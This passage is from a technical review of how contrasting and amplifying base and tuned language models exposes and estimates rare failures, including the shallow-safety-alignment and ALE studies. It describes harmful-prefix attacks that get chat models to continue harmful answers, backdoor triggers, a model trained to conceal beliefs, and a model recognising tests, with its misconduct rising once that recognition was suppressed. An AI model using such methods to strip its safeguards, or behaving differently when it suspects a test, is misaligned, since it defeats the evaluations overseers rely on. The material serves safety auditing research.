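As α increased, the sample reply to a harmless question became repetitive and then turned into a string of asterisks. The reply to another question ended in fragments of a broken web link. Zhou and colleagues compare this with a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trained too hard against an imperfect reward learns to produce worthless outputs that score well. The implicit reward here is also imperfect, and a large α favors outputs that score well because of its errors.

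Harmful rates therefore fell mainly because the output became less coherent, not because the model returned to safe behaviour. An auditor who tests only one large α could easily misread the result. In the example, the reversed model at α = 2 complies less than once in a million tries, although the base model complies in 40 percent of tries. A failed reversal does not show that tuning removed the behaviour or that the base model lacked it.

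Zhou and colleagues found that reversal fell short of direct training with their most strongly tuned models. This shortfall is harder to explain. Raising α above 1 made it worse, and these models needed a smaller α than the others. Once reversed, they tended to give brief replies, which left little room for harmful content.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token approximation causes the failure, because thorough training for harm may require changes that span a whole response. Dividing by very small probabilities from the aligned model could also be responsible. For example, a strongly tuned model may give the end-of-reply token almost no probability in the middle of a sentence, and dividing by that number would make the reply stop early. Stronger tuning makes the ratios between the two models' probabilities more extreme, which worsens both problems, and the experiment does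 not separate their effects.

### A common scale for amplification

α is hard to choose in advance because its effect depends on the pair of models. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate the change made by a training run to expose unwanted side effects. Measured from the later checkpoint, their strengths ranged from 0.3 to 20 across case studies. The largest suited a model early in its training, when the logits had barely changed. They advise lowering the strength as training continues.

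The KL divergence from the base model is a more general measure, because when Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against it, the curves for their six Qwen3-8B checkpoints roughly aligned. The checkpoints were adapters (small sets of added weights), three trained toward secure code and three toward insecure code. At the same stage of training, the insecure ones had moved the model further.

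The KL divergence is also easy to estimate. A program sums the divergence at each token of the sampled replies, without a judge. Every token contributes information, while a direct estimate of the failure rate stays at zero until the first failure appears.

A decomposition in the same paper helps to explain why the curves align. Let $q$ be the base model's failure rate and $P$ the amplified model's. Then

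$$D = d(P \,\|\, q) + P\,K_{\text{fail}} + (1-P)\,K_{\text{ok}}$$

$$d(P \,\|\, q) = P \log\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-q}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence of the amplified model from the base model. The first term depends only on how often replies fail. $K_{\text{fail}}$ and $K_{\text{ok}}$ measure how much the mix of replies has changed among failures and among acceptable replies. If amplification changed only the frequency of failure, both would be zero, and every adapter with the same $q$ would follow the same curve.

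If the base rate is one in 10,000, for example, raising the failure rate to one in ten requires a divergence of at least 0.60, and raising it to 100% requires at least 9.2. Any divergence beyond these minimums changes what the replies contain without changing how often they fail.

All six adapters concerned one coding prompt with very short completions, which left little room for such extra changes. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that these changes can distort the relation in longer texts. Chat tuning changes much besides safety, so curves for different chat models may line up less well.

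A sudden jump in KL divergence can still be a sign of over-amplification. In the four-token example, it rises from 0.12 to 8.5 between α = 0.5 and α = 1, just as the meaningless token takes over. But making a very rare failure certain also requires a large divergence, so someone has to read the replies to tell the two cases apart.

### Failures that the original models do not produce

Coherent failures can also be misleading. In one test, Reichherzer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use a safe function for loading files in YAML, a common data format. They sampled 150,000 programs directly from two checkpoints and found 13 that worked but failed a security test. All 13 used the safe function but failed because they did not handle the error that a malicious file caused. Only one of them also appeared among the amplified models' failures. Training had made the safe function more likely, so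 reversing that training should mainly bring back the unsafe function, which is a different mistake.

The mismatch did not occur for every target. For seven of the 12 targets in this set of tests, amplification also produced at least 90 percent of the failures found by direct sampling. But an auditor who has only the amplified samples cannot tell whether they include most of the failures that direct sampling would find.

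A successful reversal is therefore poor evidence of what the base model would have said. Any positive α describes a model that nobody trained, and it can make text common that the base model almost never writes. The tirade about Thanksgiving, for instance, came only from the contrast. Sampling at α = 0 shows directly what the base model says.

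## Where in a response the base model's preferences remain

Researchers can see what tuning left in place by comparing the base and aligned models without amplification. They give both models the same prompt and partial reply, record the probabilities each assigns to the next token, and repeat this at every position in the reply.

### Comparing two models on the same text

The most common measure is the KL divergence at a single position $t$:

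$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Some studies use the base rank instead, which is the place of the aligned model's top token in the base model's ranking. Others count how many tokens appear on both models' lists of likely tokens, or count the base-favoured tokens, which are those that the base model makes more probable than the aligned model does.

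These measures can give different impressions of the same change. The table's opening position is the three-token example. At the later position, the reply has begun to comply and can only continue complying or switch to a refusal. The base model switches to a refusal with probability 0.001 and the aligned model with probability 0.009.

| Measure | Opening | After a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
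| KL divergence | 2.10 | 0.012 |
| Base rank of the aligned model's top token | 3 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top two tokens | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Base-favoured tokens | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Factor by which tuning raised the odds of refusing against complying | 388 | 9 |

By divergence, rank and overlap, the models are almost identical at the later position, although tuning made a refusal there nine times as likely.

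If the text is sampled from the aligned model, the divergences at all positions add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. For text from any other source, the sum only measures how differently the models would continue text that they might never have generated.

### Most token choices barely change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They collected greedy replies to 1,000 instructions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. They call the tokens at the remaining 8 percent or so of positions shifted. Most of these were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts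 of refusals and safety warnings. Words that gave the factual content of an answer were mostly unshifted. Two other pairs of base and aligned models, built on Llama-2 and Mistral, had similarly few shifted tokens.

The KL divergence between the two models also fell as the replies went on, and towards the end the base model's probability for the aligned model's token came close to 1. Lin and colleagues (2023) took these results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also showed that, with a system prompt and three well-written example answers, base models could perform nearly as well as tuned ones, and sometimes better, on their own evaluation.

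But their measure misses some large changes. In the three-token example, the base model ranks refusal third, so this method would not count it as shifted, even though tuning raised its probability from 10 to 97 percent. A small share of shifted tokens can also determine what a reply does. A 300-token reply with 8 percent of its tokens shifted has 24 shifted tokens, and a single "cannot" near the start may be enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

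Base rank on the aligned model's replies shows whether those replies were already likely under the base model, but not whether the base model's own replies are still likely under the aligned model. The hypothesis itself remains in dispute. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites evidence that performance keeps improving with more post-training data, which suggests that tuning changes more than style.

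### Safety tuning acts mainly on the opening

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared base and aligned models on text that tuning was supposed to suppress. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests, then measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of those answers. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment.

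They say that most of the KL "budget" goes to the first few tokens. That wording is a little misleading, because the training penalty applies to text that the tuned model samples, and the chat models would almost never write these answers. The measurement does show that the models differ much less once a harmful answer is under way.

The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for base Gemma from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model has learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so tuning could make a model look safe merely by raising the probability of a few opening words.

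In the reverse test, the Llama-2 chat model's replies began with tokens from a harmful answer. Without these tokens, the model gave no harmful replies. With five of them, 42.1 percent of its replies were harmful, and with 40, 57.0 percent were. Much of the base model's ability to continue a harmful answer had therefore survived tuning. But even after 40 tokens, 43 percent of the replies were not harmful, so the chat model did not always continue the harmful answer it was given.

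The strength of this effect depends on the model. In a similar test with standard opening phrases, Bach and colleagues got harmful replies from Llama-2 7B chat in 23.0 percent of cases, Qwen 2.5 7B in 85.9 percent, Llama 3.1 8B in 90.1 percent and Qwen 3 8B in 96.1 percent. The newer models were much easier to lead into a harmful answer than Llama-2, the 2023 model that much of the early evidence comes from.

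### Tokens that the base model favours

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argued that safety training leaves later positions unfinished. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on. They also counted base-favoured tokens:

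| Position in the reply | Harmful contexts | Harmless contexts |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the 15th token | 35 | 25 |

Most of the recurring tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and the most frequent was an end-of-turn marker. Bach and colleagues conclude that the tokens the base model favours indicate where safety training is incomplete.

The existence of such tokens cannot support that conclusion. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so

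$$\sum_v \big(\pi_{\text{base}}(v) - \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big) = 0$$

and unless the two distributions are identical, the base model must favour some tokens and the aligned model others. Successful suppression also produces base-favoured tokens. If the aligned model in the three-token example complied once in a billion tries instead of once in a hundred, compliance would still be a base-favoured token, and the count would not change.

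Bach and colleagues retrained four models to resist attacks and found that the common base-favoured tokens had become more frequent. They take the rise as confirmation that the retraining worked as designed. But if the count of these tokens measured incomplete learning, it should have fallen as the models became safer.

The gap between harmful and harmless contexts is more informative than the existence of these tokens, but it has several possible causes. The harmful requests came with reply openings designed to get past a refusal, while the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, so the unusual openings could account for part of the gap. The counts also ignore how much probability each token has. Since the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, counts of 25 to 45 must come from a shortlist, probably the 100 most likely tokens.

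For the token comparison, the paper names Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned one. These belong to different releases, so some of the base-favoured tokens may reflect changes between releases rather than tuning. The mismatch may be an error in the write-up, since the appendix lists a matching Llama 3.1 base model for the main experiments.

The published divergence curves stop somewhere around the 15th to 20th token, so that is what "later" means here. Even a divergence of 0.5 per token can add up to most of the difference between two long responses. If the divergence averaged 1.8 over the first five tokens and stayed at 0.5 for the next 95, the first five would contribute 9 to the total and the rest 47.5.

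Bach and colleagues also cite the success of their defence, which lowers the scores of base-favoured tokens during sampling. That success doesn't show that training failed at those tokens, because lowering their scores exaggerates the change training made, and this would make the model safer even if training had succeeded.

### Why the models differ less later on

Low divergence late in a reply may mean only that the earlier text leaves little choice about what follows. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of turning to a refusal by nine. If the base model gives the refusal and the continuation a probability of 0.5 each, the KL divergence is 0.37. If the base model gives the continuation a probability of 0.999, the same ninefold change produces a divergence of 0.012, about 30 times smaller.

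Base models become more certain of the next token after the first few tokens of a reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that two base models gave to each successive token in a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. Even quite different models make more similar predictions as the text they share grows. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) used a small TinyLlama model to draft text for a combination of itself and Llama-2 13B, and the combination accepted more of the drafted tokens later in the reply.

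Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation based on gradients, which a training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. They argue that later tokens produce weaker gradients because they depend on a longer chain of earlier text, while early tokens also affect every prediction that follows. They define a measure of gradient size at each position but do not plot the decline they argue for. Their argument about chains is also doubtful for these models, which are transformers, because the attention mechanism connects each token directly to every earlier one.

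Qi and colleagues measured gradients by token position while fine-tuning the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful answers to remove its safety behavior. Six training steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, which were also the tokens to which the chat model had assigned the lowest probability. This suggests that gradient size depends on how unexpected a token is and only indirectly on its position.

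Lyu and colleagues argue that once the first words of a refusal are in place, the base model already predicts the rest, so training on those later tokens changes it little. They prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO change mainly the early positions if the base model's probability for each later token is close to 1, but the measured probabilities were nearer 0.5. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token, so it is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5. The mechanism is plausible, but at the measured probabilities it should weaken learning at later positions without stopping it.

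In a third account, what matters is when a reply becomes harmful. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, defines $h_t$ as the expected harm of the finished reply given its first $t$ tokens. For training that minimises expected harm, the gradient from position $t$ is the average over preceding text of

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If the first few tokens settle whether the reply will be harmful, then $h_t$ no longer depends on the next token, the covariance is zero, and later positions receive no signal.

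Young measures each position's influence by the share of the variance in harm it accounts for. Suppose that in the three-token example a compliant opening always leads to harm, a refusal never does, and after a neutral opening the second token determines the outcome, with harm as likely as not. For the base model, the first token then accounts for 45 percent of the variance and the second for 55 percent. There would then be at least as much reason for training to change the second token as the first.

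This account predicts deeper changes wherever a reply could still become harmful or harmless, whereas Bach's predicts a decline with position itself. However, Young's formula for the resulting KL divergence assumes a weak penalty on harm and treats each position as having its own parameters. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so learning at the opening can also change what the model does later.

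### How tuning narrows the range of outputs

Tuning also reduces variety in replies that have nothing to do with safety. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's responses, a measure of their unpredictability, and $N$ is their length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among five tokens would have a branching factor of 5. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, tuning typically lowered it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply sometimes from 12 to 1.2.

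The branching factor is a poor measure of rare behaviour, because Yang and colleagues calculate it after applying top-p with $p = 0.9$. In the three-token example, this leaves the base model two openings and the aligned model only a refusal, so the branching factor falls from about 2 to exactly 1. The measurement omits the 1 percent chance that the aligned model still has of complying.

In the same study, the researchers replaced the start of a reply with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model added its own text, so replies become more predictable as they grow even without tuning. Tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

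A few words of context can have a similar effect on a base model. In another experiment, Llama-3 70B wrote most of a reply, but the much smaller Llama-3 8B Instruct supplied one word whenever the larger model was uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues infer that tuning steers a model towards predictable paths that the base model already contains. The experiment shows that such paths exist, but tuning may also do other things.

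The training stage that causes most of the narrowing varies between models. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3 percent, and DPO lowered it by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent. Since stories rarely call for refusals, much of this narrowing probably has little to do with safety.

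Tuning can make some openings very unlikely while leaving the model able to reach correct answers from them. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on arithmetic word problems. The base model spread its probability over several first tokens, and it solved 70.0 percent of the problems when made to start with its top choice and 55.3 percent when made to start with its 20th. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on one first token, but it did about equally well when made to start with the others.

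### Changes deeper in the response

Training can also change the model's preferences later in a response. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model further on examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and the divergence from the base model rose substantially at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for DPO applied in stages. On 200 unsafe answers, the paper's score for how strongly training suppressed each token averaged 9.0 between positions 20 and 100 with staged DPO and 3.3 with standard DPO, so even the standard method acted well beyond the opening.

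Models that reason before answering may differ from their base models over a longer stretch of text. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and finds that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts but very low on general ones. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics produced the largest average changes at the start of a solution, with a smaller rise near the end. These averages concealed sharp peaks at scattered positions in individual solutions. An average curve for safety could also hide such peaks, including one at a late token where the aligned model would abandon a harmful answer.

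In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked the scores of words typical of refusal and compliance while four aligned models replied to attacks. The first five tokens separated successful attacks from failed ones fairly well, but the timing varied. For one question put to a Mistral model, refusal words began to outscore compliance words at the fifth token when one attack failed, but only at the 42nd when a different attack succeeded. A study that stops after 20 tokens would miss the later change.

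Two models can diverge sharply on unimportant details such as formatting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched the positions where two models disagreed most to look for differences in behaviour, but the examples it found concerned layout, such as whether a formula stood on its own line. In models that handle both images and text, *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) found that the tokens safety tuning changed most were increasingly about format as the models became more capable. Formatting is therefore likely to dominate any list of tokens the base model favours, whether or not harmful behaviour remains.

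Comparisons of token probabilities can also miss changes inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn at various points in harmful replies and examined the model's internal state there. That state distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the later the marker appeared, and much more clearly than the states at ordinary generated tokens did. Two models could therefore give nearly the same next-token probabilities late in a reply and still differ in how they represent its harmfulness.

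## Using the same contrast to find and count rare failures

Extrapolating past the base model, away from the tuned one, and sampling from the result brings back behaviour that tuning suppressed. Extrapolating past the tuned model instead exaggerates whatever tuning added, including unintended side effects. Either method can make a failure that occurs once in thousands of replies common enough to find by reading a few dozen. Estimating how often that failure occurs in the original model takes more work.

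### Exaggerating what a fine-tune added

Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire went past the tuned model by sampling from the logits

$$z_{\text{after}} + s\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

where $z_{\text{before}}$ and $z_{\text{after}}$ are the logits before and after the run and $s$ is a positive number. On the line indexed by $\alpha$, this is the point $-1-s$, which lies beyond the tuned model.

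Their main case was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad training data, but a real dataset is more likely to be mostly good with some contamination. Aranguri and McGrath therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice and asked each version what to do about an unhappy marriage. With 5 percent bad advice, a judge marked one reply in 10,000 as harmful. Amplification with $s = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common.

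Such a small $s$ can have a large effect because the changes in token probabilities multiply over a reply. If amplification makes each of 100 tokens just 6 percent more likely, the whole reply becomes about 340 times as likely. However, the judge flagged a broad range of replies as harmful. Six randomly chosen flagged replies include one that suggests getting a gun, but also one that recommends building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

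The team also tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. This model repeats a hateful phrase when the prompt contains the trigger and otherwise acts like an ordinary chatbot. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and amplification with $s = 1$ raised this to one in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden phrase without knowing the trigger. But the backdoored models in these tests already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger or amplification, so the result is only weak evidence about more carefully hidden backdoors.

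Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, Olmo 2 1B refused one mildly harmful request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 replies. After the full run, it complied once in 100 replies. When the run was 5 percent complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliant replies in 50,000, but the amplified model complied once in 25 at $s = 20$.

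That early figure is four times the finished model's rate. Aranguri and McGrath warn that amplification overestimates how often a behaviour occurs and recommend it only for detecting behaviours that other tools can then measure.

### Use on a commercial model

For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, Anthropic's researchers tried the method on a much larger model. They amplified Claude Sonnet 4.5's differences from an earlier training snapshot and from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts were invented workplace scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

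Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the earlier models to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one scenario, only the amplified model recognised the test. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may represent internally that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to say so.

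Amplification alone is weak evidence for that, because an amplified model can write things that the original never would. In a more convincing experiment from the same report, the researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity related to tests and fiction while the model worked through 100 of these scenarios. Its rate of misconduct rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9 percent, depending on the pattern, while suppressing random patterns caused no misconduct. Something related to recognising tests was therefore affecting what the model did.

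The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user with a "reality check". Anthropic links this to training against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and suggests that pushing such training too far could make a model rude. Developers can therefore use forward amplification to see where more of the same training might lead.

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared checkpoints using the model's internal activity rather than amplified sampling. Researchers looked for internal features that had become more or less active during training and found no particularly concerning patterns.

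### Reading the difference without sampling from it

Amplified sampling requires a compromise between strength and coherence. Suppose a fine-tune raises a token's probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$. The hundredfold rise may be a clear sign of what the model learned, but the token will still almost never appear. Raising its probability to about 1 percent would take an $s$ of 2.5, which may amplify the noise in other tiny probabilities enough to make the text incoherent.

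In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by running both models over ordinary web pages and recording how much the fine-tune raised each token's logit at every position. The text stays coherent however extreme the logit differences are, because neither model writes it.

With the recommended settings, the method uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how many lists each token appears on:

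$$\text{count}(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000} \sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\big[\,v \in S^{(n,t)}\,\big]$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list at position $t$ of text $n$, and the bracket counts 1 if token $v$ is on it and 0 otherwise. The 100 tokens with the highest counts form a profile of the fine-tune. Counting over so many positions also reduces the noise, since a token that tops one list by accident is less likely to appear on thousands.

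One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The profile contained tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, the token "chocolate" matches a belief that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. The tokens also depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, they included words for colours, which match a belief about replies in Spanish.

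Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. "Chocolate" is distinctive, but tokens such as "math" and "Tech" are so general that they could match many beliefs. An auditor without the list would learn which topics to investigate, but not what the model had come to believe about them.

In another test, closer to an auditor's situation, an AI agent with access to both models had to work out what a fine-tune was about. The agent did better with profiles from Diff Mining than with profiles from a rival method based on internal activations, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as relevant text. Both tests used deliberate and fairly narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to identify than the mixed effects of ordinary post-training. Diff Mining also doesn't provide failure rates.

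### Why a line can reach a rare failure

Reichherzer and colleagues point out that developers mostly count rare failures directly, even though this takes a lot of compute. For example, OpenAI ran a monitor over o1's replies to 100,000 synthetic prompts and reported that it flagged 0.17 percent of the replies.

In their running example, Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand replies from the base model and two thousand from the tuned one typically contained no failures. It took a few hundred thousand replies to confirm that tuning had made the failure rarer.

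A simple invented case shows how amplification can reduce this cost. Suppose that every reply either fails or does not, and that the base model fails once in 1,000 replies and the tuned model once in 10,000. Along the line, the failure rates are:

| $\alpha$ | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| −1 (tuned model) | 0.01% |
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.99% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50.1% |
| 4 | 90.9% |

Each step multiplies the odds of failure by about ten. While failures are rare, their odds and probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a nearly straight line. The line flattens once failures become common, because a probability cannot exceed one.

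Logit-path extrapolation uses the straight part. It estimates the failure rate at several points where failures are common enough to count, fits a line to the logarithms of these rates, and extends the line to the model of interest. In its first application, the path ran between Qwen 3 4B and a variant whose refusals had been disabled. The task was to separate harmful requests that the model sometimes answered from those it never answered in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling to do this equally well.

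Real replies have many tokens and may fail in many ways, so the line isn't guaranteed to be straight. Researchers have observed a straight line in the cases they tested, but this may not hold elsewhere.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), needs labeled replies at only one point on the line, where a judge decides whether each reply fails. ALE first amplifies the failure by reversing the fine-tune, with $\alpha$ above zero, until failures are common.

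The auditor then has to choose where to measure. For the invented case, the next table shows the estimates an auditor would get by measuring the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm at a single point, then extending a straight line back to the tuned model. The tuned model's true failure rate is 0.010 percent.

| Point of measurement | Failures expected in 1,024 replies | Slope | Estimate for the tuned model |
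|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 10 | 2.28 | 0.010% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 93 | 2.09 | 0.017% |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 513 | 1.15 | 0.50% |

Measuring at $\alpha = 1$ gives the right answer on average, but with only ten failures to count, any single estimate will be imprecise. Measuring at $\alpha = 3$ produces plenty of failures, but the line has already bent, so the estimate is 50 times too high. The best place to measure is near the end of the straight part of the line.

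ALE finds this place with the KL divergence from the base model, which requires no labels. The program draws about 128 replies at each of a dozen or more values of $\alpha$ and estimates the divergence $D(\alpha)$ at each. From the decomposition of this divergence it then keeps only $d(P \,\|\, q)$, the term that depends on how often replies fail. The approximate failure rate $\tilde P(\alpha)$ is the solution of

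$$d\big(\tilde P(\alpha) \,\|\, q_{\text{eff}}\big) = D(\alpha), \qquad q_{\text{eff}} = e^{-D_{\max}}$$

Here $D_{\max}$ is the level at which the divergence stops rising. Making a failure with base rate $q$ certain takes a divergence of $-\log q$, so a plateau at 6.9 would suggest a base rate of about one in 1,000. In real text the plateau also reflects changes in which failures occur, so the suggested rate is too low. ALE therefore uses $\tilde P$ only to find the last stretch where $\log \tilde P$ rises at a steady rate, and measures at the upper end of that stretch.

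In the running example, the scan gave $\alpha = 4.5$. The team drew 1,024 new replies at that value and labelled them all, and 124 (12 percent) failed.

### Getting the slope from the failures themselves

A rate at one point does not fix a line. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the failed replies, which both models have already computed during sampling. Let

$$d(u) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(u) - \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(u)$$

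be the implicit reward of token $u$ with its sign reversed, so that it is high for tokens that tuning suppressed. The score of a reply $y$ is

$$G_\alpha(y) = \sum_t \Big( d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi_\alpha}[\,d(u)\,] \Big)$$

and the slope at $\alpha$ is the average score of the replies that fail:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha} \log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_\alpha(y) \mid y \text{ fails}\,\big]$$

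At each token, the score compares how strongly tuning suppressed the chosen token with how strongly it suppressed the alternatives on average. A failed reply scores high if tuning suppressed it more than it suppressed the alternatives, and such a reply quickly becomes rarer as $\alpha$ falls.

The formula follows from defining the failure rate as the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies. A small change in $\alpha$ changes each of these probabilities in proportion to the reply's score. Dividing the total change by the failure rate gives an average over failing replies, weighted by how often each occurs. Sampling already produces failures at these frequencies, so a plain average over the sampled failures is enough.

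In the invented case at $\alpha = 2$, a failing reply has a $d$ of 2.30, and the average over all replies is 0.21. The slope is the difference, 2.09. If $\hat P_*$ is the failure rate measured at the chosen point $\alpha^*$ and $b$ is the slope, the estimate for any other point $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_* \, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\, b}$$

For the tuned model, at $\beta = -1$, this gives $0.091 \times e^{-3 \times 2.09}$, or about 0.00017. The base and tuned models are one unit of $\beta$ apart, so $e^b$ also estimates how many times rarer tuning made the failure.

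### Importance sampling as a cross-check

The same labelled replies give another estimate that does not depend on a straight line. Importance sampling draws replies from one distribution and reweights them to estimate a quantity under another:

$$\hat P_{\text{IS}}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ fails}\,]\, \frac{\pi_\beta(y_i)}{\pi_{\alpha^*}(y_i)}$$

A failure that is 900 times as likely in the amplified model as in the tuned one counts as 1/900 of a failure. This gives an estimate of the tuned model's failure rate that is correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be badly wrong if amplification rarely produces the failures that matter.

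Suppose the tuned model in the invented case also fails in a second way once in 10,000 replies, and that tuning never affected this failure. Its total failure rate is now 0.02 percent. Amplification leaves the second failure about as rare as before, so more than nine batches in ten do not contain it, and in those batches importance sampling gives about half the true rate. When the second failure does appear, it has a weight of about 1 instead of 1/900, and the estimate is about six times too high. Extrapolation along the slope would usually give 0.017 percent, which is close to the true total only because it overestimates the first kind of failure and misses the second.

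### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each of which is one model's failure rate on one coding task. Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Each labelled batch had 1,024 replies and was usually used for both models in a pair.

Twenty-nine of the targets were short expressions like the one in the running example. The other 12 were complete functions, which can be wrong in several ways, from a public benchmark of secure programming. The team also tested importance sampling at a point chosen by a small labelled trial, a selection rule from Angell and colleagues. The median error below is the factor by which a typical estimate was above or below the direct count.

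| Method | Median error, expressions | Replies labelled | Median error, functions | Replies labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolation | 1.36 | 14,300 | 1.39 | 7,200 |
| ALE, importance sampling | 1.35 | 14,300 | 1.30 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling with labelled trial | 1.19 | 56,100 | 1.42 | 20,700 |

ALE reduces the amount of labelling more than the amount of sampling. Including the unlabelled scan, it drew about 50,000 replies for the short expressions, nearly as many as the method with the labelled trial. This trade-off is worthwhile when labelling takes a lot of work, but in these tests it took little, because a parser or a set of automatic tests judged each program.

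On 32 of the short-expression targets, fitting a line to four points, as logit-path extrapolation does, had a median error of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE with the same number of labels. Direct sampling did far worse. In a larger set of 49 targets, 1,024 direct replies contained no failures for 30 of them. ALE remained useful with fewer labels. With 256 per batch, 39 of its 49 estimates were within a factor of three.

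The point of measurement mattered as much as in the invented case. When the team moved it up by one unit of $\alpha$, only six of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. ALE therefore gives no estimate when more than half the labelled replies fail. This rule excluded one pair of models for which the extrapolated estimates would have been too high by factors of 11 and 71. The team added the rule after obtaining the direct counts for that pair, so the rule still needs to be tested on new cases.

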